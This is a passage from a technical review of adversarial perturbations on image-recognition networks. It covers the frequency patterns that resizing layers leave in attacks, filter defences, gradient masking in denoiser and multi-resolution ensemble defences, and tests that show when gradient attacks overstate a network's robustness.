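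The usual score for such networks is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the prediction and the correct labelling overlap by the area that either covers, then averages over classes. On clean validation images, ICNet scored 67.25% and FCN 48.48%.

Kapoor and colleagues used four attack methods with quite different goals. Momentum FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step along a running total of past gradients, and the least likely method both push the network towards chosen wrong answers. Iterative mirror is meant to confuse the network, and the fourth method builds its perturbation without using any images. Each attack ran for 20 steps, mostly with an L∞ budget of 5 or 10 brightness levels out of 255. For each attack, the team computed the spectrum of the perturbation alone and averaged it over all 2,975 training images.

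The average spectrum had a grid of strong frequencies on ICNet and a box on FCN. Nearly every image attacked on ICNet had the same grid, so the averaging did not create it. All four attacks produced the grid. Raising the budget from 5 to 20 levels, or the number of steps from 10 to 50, changed only how strong it was.

A theorem in Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, explains why a resizing layer should leave a grid in the spectrum. When a convolution of stride $s$ is applied to a row of $N$ pixels, aliasing maps waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of $N/s$ to the same output frequency. The input patterns that the convolution amplifies most can therefore be written as sums of waves spaced $N/s$ apart in frequency. With 2,048 pixels and a stride of 4, the spacing is 512 cycles per row. Bilinear shrinking by a whole number also applies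 a fixed filter and then skips pixels, so the same rule covers it.

The sign step in momentum FGSM removes differences in size, so the grid in these attacks must come from the positions of the zeros and the signs.

The comparison between ICNet and FCN does not by itself prove that the layers are responsible. Kapoor and colleagues downloaded ICNet already trained and trained FCN themselves, so the two networks differ in their training as well as their design. Their next experiment is better evidence.

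### Changing the interpolation

Kapoor and colleagues changed the type of interpolation at ICNet's six resizing points and repeated the momentum FGSM attack on all 2,975 images. They compared four types:

- nearest-neighbour, which copies a single pixel;
- bilinear, the original;
- bicubic, which draws on a wider neighbourhood than bilinear;
- area, which averages all the pixels that the new pixel covers.

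The grid became weaker with the more advanced methods. The transpose rule predicts this for the shrinking steps, because nearest-neighbour shrinking skips pixels while area shrinking averages them.

Kapoor and colleagues kept all other parameters of the model and the attack constant and mention no retraining, so the four versions of the network evidently shared one set of weights. Because the learned filters were the same, the resizing must account for the change in the grid.

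It is weaker evidence about networks that anyone would deploy. A network trained with one kind of interpolation may work badly with another, much as Herdt and colleagues' ResNet34 lost accuracy when they smoothed its strided layers without retraining. A network trained with area interpolation from the start might also learn filters that produce their own pattern. And Kapoor and colleagues compared the four versions by their spectra, not by how much the attack damaged each.

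### Filtering the pattern out

If the perturbations against a network always occupy the same frequencies, a defender can weaken those frequencies in every image before the network processes it. Kapoor and colleagues did this with a Wiener filter, a standard tool for removing noise from signals. Let $X_k$ and $R_k$ be the Fourier coefficients of the clean image and of the perturbation at frequency $k$. The filter multiplies the incoming image's coefficient at that frequency by

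$$G_k=\frac{|X_k|^2}{|X_k|^2+|R_k|^2}$$

and then transforms the result back into an image. Where the photograph has nine times the power of the perturbation, $G_k$ is 0.9 and little changes. Where the two are equal, the filter halves the coefficient. Among filters of this kind, it gives the smallest mean squared error if the image and the perturbation are uncorrelated.

A defender does not know $X_k$ and $R_k$ for a new image. Kapoor and colleagues therefore averaged $G_k$ over the training images and, in a combined version, over the attacks as well. Averaging works only if the ratio of image to perturbation at each frequency is similar across images, which is why the stability of the grid matters.

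The combined filter raised mIoU under attack by about 6 points on ICNet and 3 on FCN, averaged over the L∞ attacks on the 500 validation images. It lowered mIoU on clean images by half a point. A filter computed from momentum FGSM alone did better, with gains of 8 and 3.36 points, although most of the attacks were not used to compute it. This supports the finding that different attacks share one pattern.

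The advantage over generic noise removal was less clear. Non-local means, which averages pixels with similar surroundings and uses no information about the network, gained 5.8 points on ICNet, almost as much as the combined filter, but only 0.61 points on FCN.

In those tests the attacker did not know about the filter. Kapoor and colleagues also ran momentum FGSM on ICNet with BPDA, which approximates the defence on the backward pass. The combined filter kept a higher mIoU than any other single method, and adding non-local means raised it further.

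BPDA is an odd choice against this filter, because the filter's gradient doesn't need to be approximated. The filter is the matrix $W=F^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(G)\,F$, where $F$ is the Fourier transform. Since $G$ is real and has the same value at $k$ and $-k$, $W$ equals its own transpose, so an attacker can get the exact gradient by running the incoming gradient through the same filter. If the defender also rounds the filtered image to whole brightness levels, the attacker can ignore the rounding in the backward pass.

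The difference between the exact gradient and an approximate one can matter. Suppose the gradient that arrives at the filter has strength 1 at each of two frequencies, and the filter keeps 90% of one and 20% of the other. The first-order gains under an L2 budget $\varepsilon$ are:

| Attack | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|
| No filter | 1.41$\varepsilon$ |
| Filter present, attacker ignores it | 0.78$\varepsilon$ |
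| Filter present, attacker skips it on the backward pass | 0.78$\varepsilon$ |
| Filter present, attacker uses the exact gradient | 0.92$\varepsilon$ |

The usual BPDA shortcut of skipping the layer divides the perturbation evenly between the two frequencies and wastes much of it on the one the filter blocks. The exact gradient concentrates the perturbation on the frequency that gets through. The filter gives some real protection in this example, but testing it with the shortcut would make that protection look stronger than it is.

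A more general reason for doubt is that an attacker who is shut out of some frequencies can use others. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added waves of a fixed size to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time, and recorded the errors of a Wide ResNet. With ordinary training, the network was highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore do not expect JPEG compression and similar filters to stop a determined attack.

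### How convolution shapes the spectrum

Convolution, like resizing, also influences the pattern. An ordinary convolution treats every position alike, so a wave that enters it comes out as the same wave, only stronger or weaker. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that when a stack of such layers has wrap-around edges and no nonlinear functions, the input it amplifies most can be a single wave.

Real networks are nonlinear, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the idea by adding one fixed wave to ImageNet photographs. With the perturbation limited to 10/255, the wave changed a ResNet50's prediction on 38.7% of the photographs, compared with 8.5% for random noise. Fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, mostly lacked this sensitivity to particular frequencies. When Tsuzuku and Sato ran FGSM on the convolutional networks, the perturbations had most of their power at the frequencies to which the networks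 were sensitive. Those frequencies varied with both the dataset and the architecture.

They suggest that two of their networks, LeNet and DenseNet, were harder to fool because max pooling mixes the waves. This explanation is doubtful, because VGG also uses max pooling, and a single wave fooled it on 95.8% of images from CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10.

In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) isolated the role of the kernel by training small networks on CIFAR-10 with four types of layer: fully connected layers, convolutions with kernels as wide as the image, ordinary convolutions with small kernels, and locally connected layers, which have small windows but separate weights at every position. High frequencies were strongest in the perturbations against the networks with small, shared kernels.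 Their mathematical explanation is that a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies, so small kernels make it easier for networks to learn high-frequency patterns.

To check this, they hid a faint signal, different for each class, in the high frequencies of both the training and test images. A three-layer linear network with small kernels used it to reach 98.5% accuracy. The equivalent network with image-wide kernels reached 41.0%, and the locally connected one reached 54.7%. Architecture can therefore affect a perturbation through both the route that the gradient takes back to the pixels and the features that the network learns. Kapoor and colleagues' interpolation test concerns the route, because the weights stayed the same.

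In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a small classifier to identify a network's kernel size, activation function and share of weights set to zero, given only a perturbation made against it. Each property had three possible values, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. For ResNet9 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95% with L∞ PGD perturbations but 44% with those from the gradient-free Square Attack, so most of the information evidently comes from the gradient.

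These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The study used 135 networks, one for each combination of properties, and the main test used new images but the same networks. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise individual networks rather than a general property such as a 5×5 kernel. It also did poorly on types of attack missing from its training data.

Attacks on convolutional networks do their damage at different frequencies from attacks on vision transformers, which process an image as patches. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, made adversarial images with PGD and then removed all frequencies above a cutoff. As they raised the cutoff, the accuracy of ordinary CNNs on CIFAR-10 rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the damaging part of the perturbation lay in the middle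 and high frequencies. For transformers, accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on adversarial images than on clean ones even when only low frequencies remained. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering as a defense for CNNs, but their attacker did not know about the filter.

### Training and data shape it too

Attacks on the same architecture can have very different frequency spectra depending on how the network was trained. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on two Wide ResNets, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. The perturbations against the normally trained network spread almost evenly over all frequencies, so they had a larger share of high frequencies than natural photographs do. Those against the adversarially trained network lay mostly in the low frequencies. They also warn that these spectra depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation, so an average spectrum describes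 one attack procedure and not every perturbation that could fool the network.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured the input gradient directly. They prove that its Fourier transform is the gradient with respect to the image's own Fourier coefficients, provided the transform preserves lengths. Each entry then gives the network's sensitivity to one wave. With $F(u,v)$ for the transformed gradient and $r$ for the distance from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number, they compute the share of power in each ring,

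$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge1}|F(u,v)|^2},$$

and average it over 1,000 images.

With ordinary training, a ResNet50 was most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to low ones on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and to a broad range with a peak in the middle on ImageNet. Adversarial training shifted its sensitivity towards low frequencies on all three datasets. Architecture also made a difference on ImageNet, where InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies and a vision transformer to middle and high ones, although many popular convolutional networks had similar sensitivity curves. Chen and colleagues instead found low-frequency perturbations for transformers on smaller images, so neither result can be assumed to hold across datasets and measures.

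Krishnamachari and colleagues also deliberately shifted the gradient spectrum. They added a penalty to the training loss for the share of gradient power outside a chosen frequency band. Depending on the band, the same ResNet50 became most sensitive to low, middle or high frequencies, and the spectra of attacks on it shifted accordingly.

These results are consistent with the grid that Kapoor and colleagues found. The ring measure adds up power at all positions at the same distance from zero frequency, so it doesn't show a grid of isolated peaks. Training can shift the balance between slow and fast waves while a fixed interpolation layer determines the spacing of the peaks.

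The cause of FCN's box is harder to identify, because training can also produce one. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 on images from which a square filter had removed the high frequencies. On two of their datasets, the perturbations against this network also had a clear square outline in the spectrum. Kapoor and colleagues do not trace FCN's box to a particular layer.

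### A pattern is not a measure of robustness

Kapoor and colleagues' results are good evidence that architecture shapes the perturbation, but they do not show that the attacks were weak or that anyone overestimated ICNet's robustness.

Other studies found large changes in the spectrum with little or no change in robustness. In Ortega Caro and colleagues' experiments, PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for all 18 networks, whether the perturbations were high or low frequency. The networks could still have differed in how large a perturbation each needed, since success rates this close to 100% would not show it, but the results give no evidence that any spectrum protected a network.

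Huang and colleagues' three versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 make the same point with a single architecture:

| Training | Perturbations | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Include high frequencies | 94.43% | 0% |
| On low-pass filtered images | Mostly low frequencies | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | Mostly low frequencies | 81.98% | 51.69% |

A low-frequency spectrum accompanied robustness in one case and almost total failure in another.

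The frequencies of a network's adversarial perturbations can correlate almost perfectly with its robustness without causing it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied convolutional networks trained to match activity recorded from the human visual cortex, a training method that makes them somewhat more robust. Across these networks and their controls, robustness rose with the share of perturbation power between 28 and 56 cycles per image, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They then trained other networks to rely on that band. The perturbations shifted into it as intended, but robustness fell. Training networks to rely on the lowest frequencies helped slightly at best, even though it shifted the spectrum far more than training on the brain data had.

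To test whether a grid hinders an attack, one could keep the network fixed and change only the gradient. For example, an experiment could attack the same images twice on an ICNet that uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, with the same budget and number of steps. The first attack would use the true gradient, and the second would substitute area interpolation on the backward pass, which should weaken the grid. The network's output for any given image is the same in both cases, so its true robustness is also the same, and any difference in mIoU comes from the attack. If the smoothed gradient produced a lower mIoU, the grid had been making the network look more robust than it is. The transpose rule gives no reason to expect this from the interpolation layer alone, since that layer's gradient is exact, but an attack takes many sign steps through a nonlinear network, so the experiment would still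 be needed.

Testing whether the choice of interpolation changes robustness itself requires retraining. One would train several copies of ICNet with each type of interpolation, check that their clean scores are similar, and attack them over a range of perturbation budgets, including with attacks that do not use the network's gradient. For each image, only the most damaging result would count. If the versions differed under PGD but not by this worst-case measure, PGD would have overestimated the robustness of some of them. If they still differed, the interpolation would probably have affected robustness.

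## Can a network resist gradient attacks without being robust?

Yes, a network can keep most of its accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack, then lose nearly all of it once the attacker stops relying on the network's exact gradient. This happened to a classifier with a small denoising network in front of it and to a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which classifies an image from several resolutions at once. The second case is also relevant to whether resizing can hide a gradient.

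### A denoiser in front of a classifier

Boytsov and colleagues took trained ResNet and vision transformer classifiers and placed a DnCNN in front of each. DnCNN is a convolutional network for removing noise from photographs. Because it has a skip connection, its convolutions only have to compute a correction to the image.

They froze the classifier and trained only the front end, using adversarial images generated with PGD. This training lasted at most one pass through the training set, at a learning rate of around one millionth. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally takes dozens of passes. After so little training, the front end still returned almost the same image it received, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

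A ResNet-18 without the front end had 0% accuracy under PGD on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With the front end, it scored as follows, on samples of 500 and 200 images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 70% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 88% | 68% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks (APGD and FAB) | 75% | 28% |
| PGD with a gradient estimated from the loss alone | 5% | 23% |
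| Square Attack | 1% | 2% |
| PGD that skips the front end on the backward pass | 0% | 0% |

The attack in the last row is a form of BPDA. Since the front end barely alters the image, Boytsov and colleagues used the gradient of the classifier alone in place of the whole network's gradient. This attack took 10 steps, compared with 50 for the ordinary PGD attack, and fooled the network on every image, which shows that PGD had missed perturbations that work.

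The standard AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so it would have exposed this network. Boytsov and colleagues therefore built an ensemble of three networks that picks one at random for each query. Square Attack keeps a change to the image only if the scores get worse for the correct class, and in a random ensemble they can get worse just because a different network was picked. Three ordinary ResNet-18s combined this way kept 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack, but only 2% under PGD. Adding front ends to all three raised accuracy under PGD to 89%, but accuracy under BPDA was only 3%.

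AutoAttack did worst against ensembles whose classifiers had already had some adversarial training. With a training budget of 2/255, AutoAttack's gradient attacks lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 94.4% to 92.4%, and Square Attack lowered it to 90.8%. A transfer attack built on the bare classifier lowered it to 18.2%. The other two training budgets make the problem plainer still:

| Training budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the transfer attack |
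|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 80.2% | 45.2% |

Anyone who ranked these ensembles by AutoAttack would put them in exactly the wrong order.

### Why an exact gradient can mislead

Earlier cases of gradient masking mostly involved a step without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. The DnCNN front end has no such step, and it has a skip connection, which usually helps gradients flow. But even when a network is differentiable everywhere, its derivative at one point may not hold a short distance away.

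Write the front end as $f(x)=x+r(x)$, where $r$ is the correction that the convolutions compute. If $h$ is the gradient that arrives from the classifier, the input gradient is

$$g=h+J_r^{\top}h,$$

where $J_r$ holds the derivatives of $r$. The skip connection supplies the first term, which is the useful one. Nothing stops the second term from swamping it, because a correction can be tiny and still have steep slopes.

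Take a single pixel with a value between 0 and 1, and let $r(x)=0.001\sin(50{,}000x)$. The correction is never more than about a quarter of a brightness level, so the classifier's answers hardly change. But the derivative of $f$ is $1+50\cos(50{,}000x)$, which ranges from −49 to 51 and is negative at about 49% of positions. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, the exact gradient gives the wrong direction almost half the time, and an FGSM step over many such pixels achieves only about 1% of the possible rise in the loss. PGD does little better, since each step moves the pixel across dozens of these oscillations. An attacker who ignores $r$ on the backward pass gets the direction right every time.

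This example is an illustration. Boytsov and colleagues did not establish that their front ends behave this way, though their measurements are compatible with it. They traced the gradients through networks with a ResNet-152 classifier and found no infinite or undefined values and no sign that the gradients had vanished. However, the extreme values were one to two orders of magnitude more extreme in networks with a front end.

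The training method may explain how such a front end arises. Adversarial training adjusts the front end to lower the loss on images that PGD produces. The loss can fall either because the front end removes the effect of the perturbations or because it makes PGD fail. Making PGD fail was probably easier, because the classifier was frozen and only tiny weight changes were possible.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

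Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a classifier that processes each image at several resolutions. It shrinks a 32×32 CIFAR image to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4, then enlarges each version back to 32×32. Stacking these with the original gives 12 colour channels instead of 3. The network adds random noise to each version, both at the low resolution and after enlargement. It also shifts each version by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. The idea came from the human eye, which makes constant small movements and sees less detail away from the centre of its gaze.

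The classifier is a ResNet with a new first layer for the 12 channels. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attach a small linear classifier to each intermediate layer, having observed that an attack on the final layer often leaves the earlier layers' answers intact. They combine all these answers with a rule they call CrossMax:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's largest logit, so that no single predictor dominates.
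2. For each class, subtract the largest value that any predictor gives it, so that no class wins through one outlier.
3. Score each class by the median of the remaining values, or by a fixed rank such as the third highest.

At a budget of 8/255, without adversarial training, the reported accuracy under AutoAttack rose with each addition:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution ResNet-152 alone | 41% | 25% |
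| With CrossMax over its layers | 53% | 46% |
| With CrossMax over three such models | 72% | 48% |

At the time, the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench scored about 74% and 43%. A little adversarial training raised the new defence's scores to 78% and 51%.

There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. The CIFAR-10 figures are uncertain by about four points in either direction because they come from 128 test images. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, so the comparison was with deterministic ones. The figures also come from AutoAttack's version for randomised networks, which runs only APGD and averages the gradient over the network's random choices. This version omits Square Attack, so it has no attack that works without gradients.

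Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered gradient masking. When they replaced the ranking step of CrossMax with a plain average, robust accuracy fell but did not collapse, which they took as evidence that the ranking was not hiding the gradient. This is a weak test because every variant kept the noisy multi-resolution input and was evaluated with AutoAttack. They also showed that attacks on their model contain recognisable features of the target class, while attacks on ordinary classifiers look like noise. They proposed that models with interpretable attacks tend to be robust.

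### The dispute over the attack

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attacked the defence with standard adaptive techniques. They attribute the defence's severe gradient masking to its randomness and ensembling method. The version they attacked had a reported robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They reduced these figures to 4% and 1% in their first evaluation, and to 11% and 14% in their revised one.

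The revision was made because the attack had a bug. It ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round kept its changes within 8/255 but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the perturbation grew from 8/255 after one round to about 16/255 after two, 24/255 after three and 31/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, which is plainly visible. Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the evaluation's first and last authors, acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

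Fort argues that the defence keeps meaningful robustness when the attack stays within the budget. Zhang and colleagues had attacked a demonstration version from a public notebook. Fort attacked a stronger one that combines all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100.

The two results are compatible, since they come from different models and each is only an upper bound. Both also indicate that the original evaluation overstated robustness. That evaluation gave 46% for a CrossMax combination of one ResNet-152's layers on CIFAR-100, so if Fort's figure is close to 20%, a properly bounded adaptive attack cut the accuracy by more than half. The revised 11% and 14% are better than the near-zero accuracy of an undefended network, but far below the roughly 50% that a small adversarially trained ResNet-18 reaches on CIFAR-10.

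Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count. At a lecture in Lausanne, the audience saw two perturbed images and a short list of classes. Most people mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model did. If a perturbation changes what people see, it is questionable to call the model's answer an error. But two chosen images and a short list of answers don't show how often this happens. The argument also doesn't justify the AutoAttack figures, which were too high because AutoAttack missed perturbations that a better attack found.

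### How much of the masking comes from resizing?

Resizing probably contributes little robustness, though nobody in this dispute measured its effect separately. Zhang and colleagues attacked the defence as a whole, and no step of their attack separates the effect of resizing from that of the noise or the ensembling. The 41% for the multi-resolution network alone doesn't isolate the effect of resizing either, because that network also adds noise and shifts the image.

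The resizing itself is linear, so its gradient is exact and cannot mislead an attack in the way the oscillating correction does.

Resizing can, however, limit the attacker. If shrinking averages the pixels, a fine checkerboard of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ cancels out in the three smaller copies and affects only the full-resolution one. Brightening an 8×8 block by $\varepsilon$ affects all four copies, because that block is one pixel of the 4×4 version. An attacker who must fool all the copies therefore needs coarse patterns. That would be a small gain in real robustness, and the gradient would reflect it correctly. The need for coarse patterns may also explain why the attacks look like objects.

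The noise is a more likely cause of masking. During training it had a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the budget of 8/255. The gradient changes with each draw of the noise, and averaging over a limited number of draws doesn't remove all of that variation.

CrossMax is another likely cause because its median, like max pooling, passes the gradient to only one input. If three predictors give the attacker's target class scores of 2, 3 and 7, the median is 3, and only the predictor with that score receives a gradient. Raising its score helps the attacker until it passes 7, when a different predictor becomes the median and the gradient switches to it. Averaging would send a gradient to all three predictors.

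In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Jordan built an attack on an ordinary ensemble of ten networks and transferred it to a CrossMax ensemble of the same networks. The attack reduced robust accuracy from about 77% to about 2%. The two ensembles differ only in their combination rule, so CrossMax alone can evidently hide nearly all of an ensemble's vulnerability.

### Random resizing

Other defences resize the image by a random amount before classifying it, in the hope that a perturbation made for one size will fail at another. An attacker can respond with EOT, averaging the gradient over many random sizes at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked whether the averaging is necessary in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*.

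A random rescaling defence by Xie and colleagues did not resist gradient attacks. An earlier adaptive attack always succeeded using 1,000 steps with 30 random draws each, or 30,000 gradient computations. PGD with 200 steps and one draw per step also always succeeded, with 1/150 as many computations. Single-draw attacks succeeded on at least 96% of images against four other randomised defences. Even with one draw per step, PGD uses many random draws over its many small steps, and their effects average out.

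EOT starts to matter when the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on networks that add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, using 1,000 gradient computations per attack. Attacks with 100 steps, each averaging gradients over 10 noise draws, succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for attacks with 1,000 steps of one draw. Boytsov and colleagues found a similar pattern in random ensembles. Plain PGD defeated an ensemble of three networks with the same architecture, evidently because the same perturbations fool all three. An ensemble of a ResNet-152, a Wide ResNet and a transformer, each with light adversarial training, kept 64% accuracy under plain PGD but only 29% under AutoAttack, which used EOT.

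Gao and colleagues also argue that random preprocessing has a built-in limit. To keep its clean accuracy, the network must learn to give the same answer whatever the random draw, but a draw that doesn't change the answer can't affect the attack either.

They prove this for a simple case. The input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1, and the attacker may move the input by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a variance of 1 for the random number, their formulas give:

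| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | All inputs still correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues use the measure in the third column, by which the defence appears to help until the majority vote cancels the benefit. The last column shows robust accuracy in the usual sense, and by that measure the random shift never helps. The two measures differ because the shift makes the classifier wrong on more inputs before any attack, and the third column does not count those inputs as successes for the attacker.

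### Where AutoAttack fails

AutoAttack is still reliable for ordinary adversarially trained networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran 17 attacks on the top CIFAR-10 models and found robust accuracies within one percentage point of those from a single strong attack. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues removed parts of AutoAttack one at a time. On three adversarially trained models, the two APGD attacks accounted for almost all of its success. On a fourth model, known to mask its gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 76% to 87%, while FAB, the remaining gradient attack, added nothing.

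AutoAttack fails when a network gives APGD and FAB a misleading gradient and gives Square Attack random scores. Its procedure for randomised models makes this worse. When the software detects randomness, it prints a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss and recommends the version without Square Attack. That version averages 20 gradients computed at the same image. Averaging smooths out the network's randomness but does not remove the effect of a steep, fixed correction like the one in the single-pixel example, which gives the same misleading derivative every time.

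Adversarial training doesn't rule out masking either. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing tool, cites Li and colleagues, who found masking in networks trained with TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, at certain batch sizes and learning rates. It also cites Kassis and colleagues, who found that evaluators had overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification, in which a generative model cleans each image before classification. The evaluators had computed the gradients incorrectly and tested each image with only one random purification.

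### Tests for gradient masking

Several tests that need little computation can detect masking by comparing attacks. An attacker with the network's exact gradient has more information than one without it, and should do at least as well. If the attack that uses the gradient does worse, the gradient is an unreliable guide to adversarial examples.

**More steps and restarts.** If robust accuracy keeps falling as PGD takes more steps, the shorter attack was too weak and its result is not usable. A stable figure is harder to interpret, since it can mean either that few successful perturbations exist or that the gradient is useless. Fifty steps with five restarts hardly affected the networks with a denoising front end. One way to distinguish the two is the first-order stationary condition, which Li and colleagues used for TRADES. For an L∞ budget it is

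$$c=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-g\cdot\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the perturbed image and $\delta$ the perturbation so far. This is the first-order gain that the attack has still not collected. It is zero when every pixel with a gradient has moved by the full budget in the right direction. A value that stays large after many steps means that the attack is not settling anywhere.

**Larger budgets.** True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it must be zero at a budget of 1, because the attacker can replace the image with any other. An attack that leaves accuracy above zero at that budget is broken. Boytsov and colleagues found that accuracy with the front end declined slowly and stayed above zero at this maximum budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, reports a similar failure for a small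 ResNet-20, where every iterative attack that used the cross-entropy loss left some accuracy at the maximum budget, 16% in one case. More attacks of the same kind would not have helped, so the study changed the loss.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. The gradients of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's model turned an image of a bicycle into a snake at 64/255, yet AutoAttack missed many perturbations that fooled the model at 8/255. Gradients that are useful over long distances can therefore still be misleading over short ones, so measuring accuracy at many budgets helps. Minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, give accuracy at every budget in one run. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compares ensembles of such attacks with AutoAttack at 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image.

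**Finite differences and queries.** An attacker can estimate a slope from the loss alone, by computing it slightly to either side of the current image:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+\eta e_i)-L(x-\eta e_i)}{2\eta},$$

where $e_i$ changes only pixel value $i$, by the amount $\eta$. In the single-pixel example, $\eta=0.01$ gives a slope for $f$ between 0.9 and 1.1, so the estimate always has the right sign even though the exact derivative is wrong nearly half the time. The larger step averages out the oscillations.

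The drawback is the amount of computation. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values and needs 6,144 evaluations per step. For ImageNet, Boytsov and colleagues changed all the pixels in a block together, which takes fewer evaluations but is less precise.

They also ran a control on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a front end. Ordinary PGD left 42% accuracy and the finite-difference version left 53%, so the exact gradient worked better, as it should. With the front end on an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, ordinary PGD left 88% and the finite-difference version left only 5%. A large further drop in accuracy when Square Attack is run after the gradient attacks is also a warning that the gradients are misleading. If neither finite differences nor Square Attack lowers accuracy further, the result is informative for a deterministic network but not for a randomised one, whose changing scores hinder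 both methods.

The best surrogate for a transfer attack is usually the same network without the suspect part, such as the classifier without its front end or the ensemble with a plain average instead of CrossMax. If perturbations built on the surrogate work better than those built on the target, the target is masking its gradient. If they fail, the surrogate may be too different from the target. AutoAttack can also cause a transfer attack to fail, because it returns the unchanged image whenever it fails to fool the surrogate (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021, *Indicators of Attack Failure*). The target then receives a clean image, even though the discarded perturbation might have fooled it.

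Pintor and colleagues turned checks of this kind into six automatic indicators, each linked to a remedy:

| Problem | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A layer gives no usable gradient | The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| The gradient is noisy | The loss varies by 10% or more among 100 points within a distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| The software discards a success | An earlier step fooled the network but the final one does not | Return the best step |
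| The attack stops too soon | The last 10 steps still bring at least 1% of the total progress | More or larger steps |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The perturbation fools the surrogate but not the target | Include the missing part |
| The attack is stuck | It fails even with no limit on the perturbation | A different loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the third problem in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. They warn against treating a lack of detected problems as proof of robustness, since the indicators detect only known ones. In the single-pixel example, the first two indicators would probably detect nothing, because the gradient is not zero and the loss hardly varies. The last indicator would be more likely to reveal the problem, as the budget test did for the real front ends.

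The first attack on Ensemble everything everywhere contained an error that made the defence look weaker than it was, and none of the six would have caught it. To catch it, an evaluator needs to compare each finished image with the original and confirm that no pixel has changed by more than the budget.

The most direct way to test whether a single layer masks gradients is to keep its forward pass and use a smoother gradient on the backward pass. For example, the attack can use the gradient of area interpolation on an ICNet that uses nearest-neighbour interpolation. If robust accuracy falls, the layer's original gradient was keeping the attack from finding some adversarial perturbations. If it stays the same or rises, the layer is less likely to be the cause of masking, although a different replacement gradient might still strengthen the attack.

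For a denoiser that hardly alters the image, the replacement is easy to choose because the gradient can pass through unchanged. An interpolation layer resizes the image, so its replacement must also resize it. Kapoor and colleagues changed ICNet's interpolation in both the forward and backward passes, and Herdt and colleagues used their backward hook only for saliency maps. Neither experiment therefore shows whether the grids that resizing leaves in a gradient ever protect a network from attack.

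## Does resizing help an attack built on one network to fool another?

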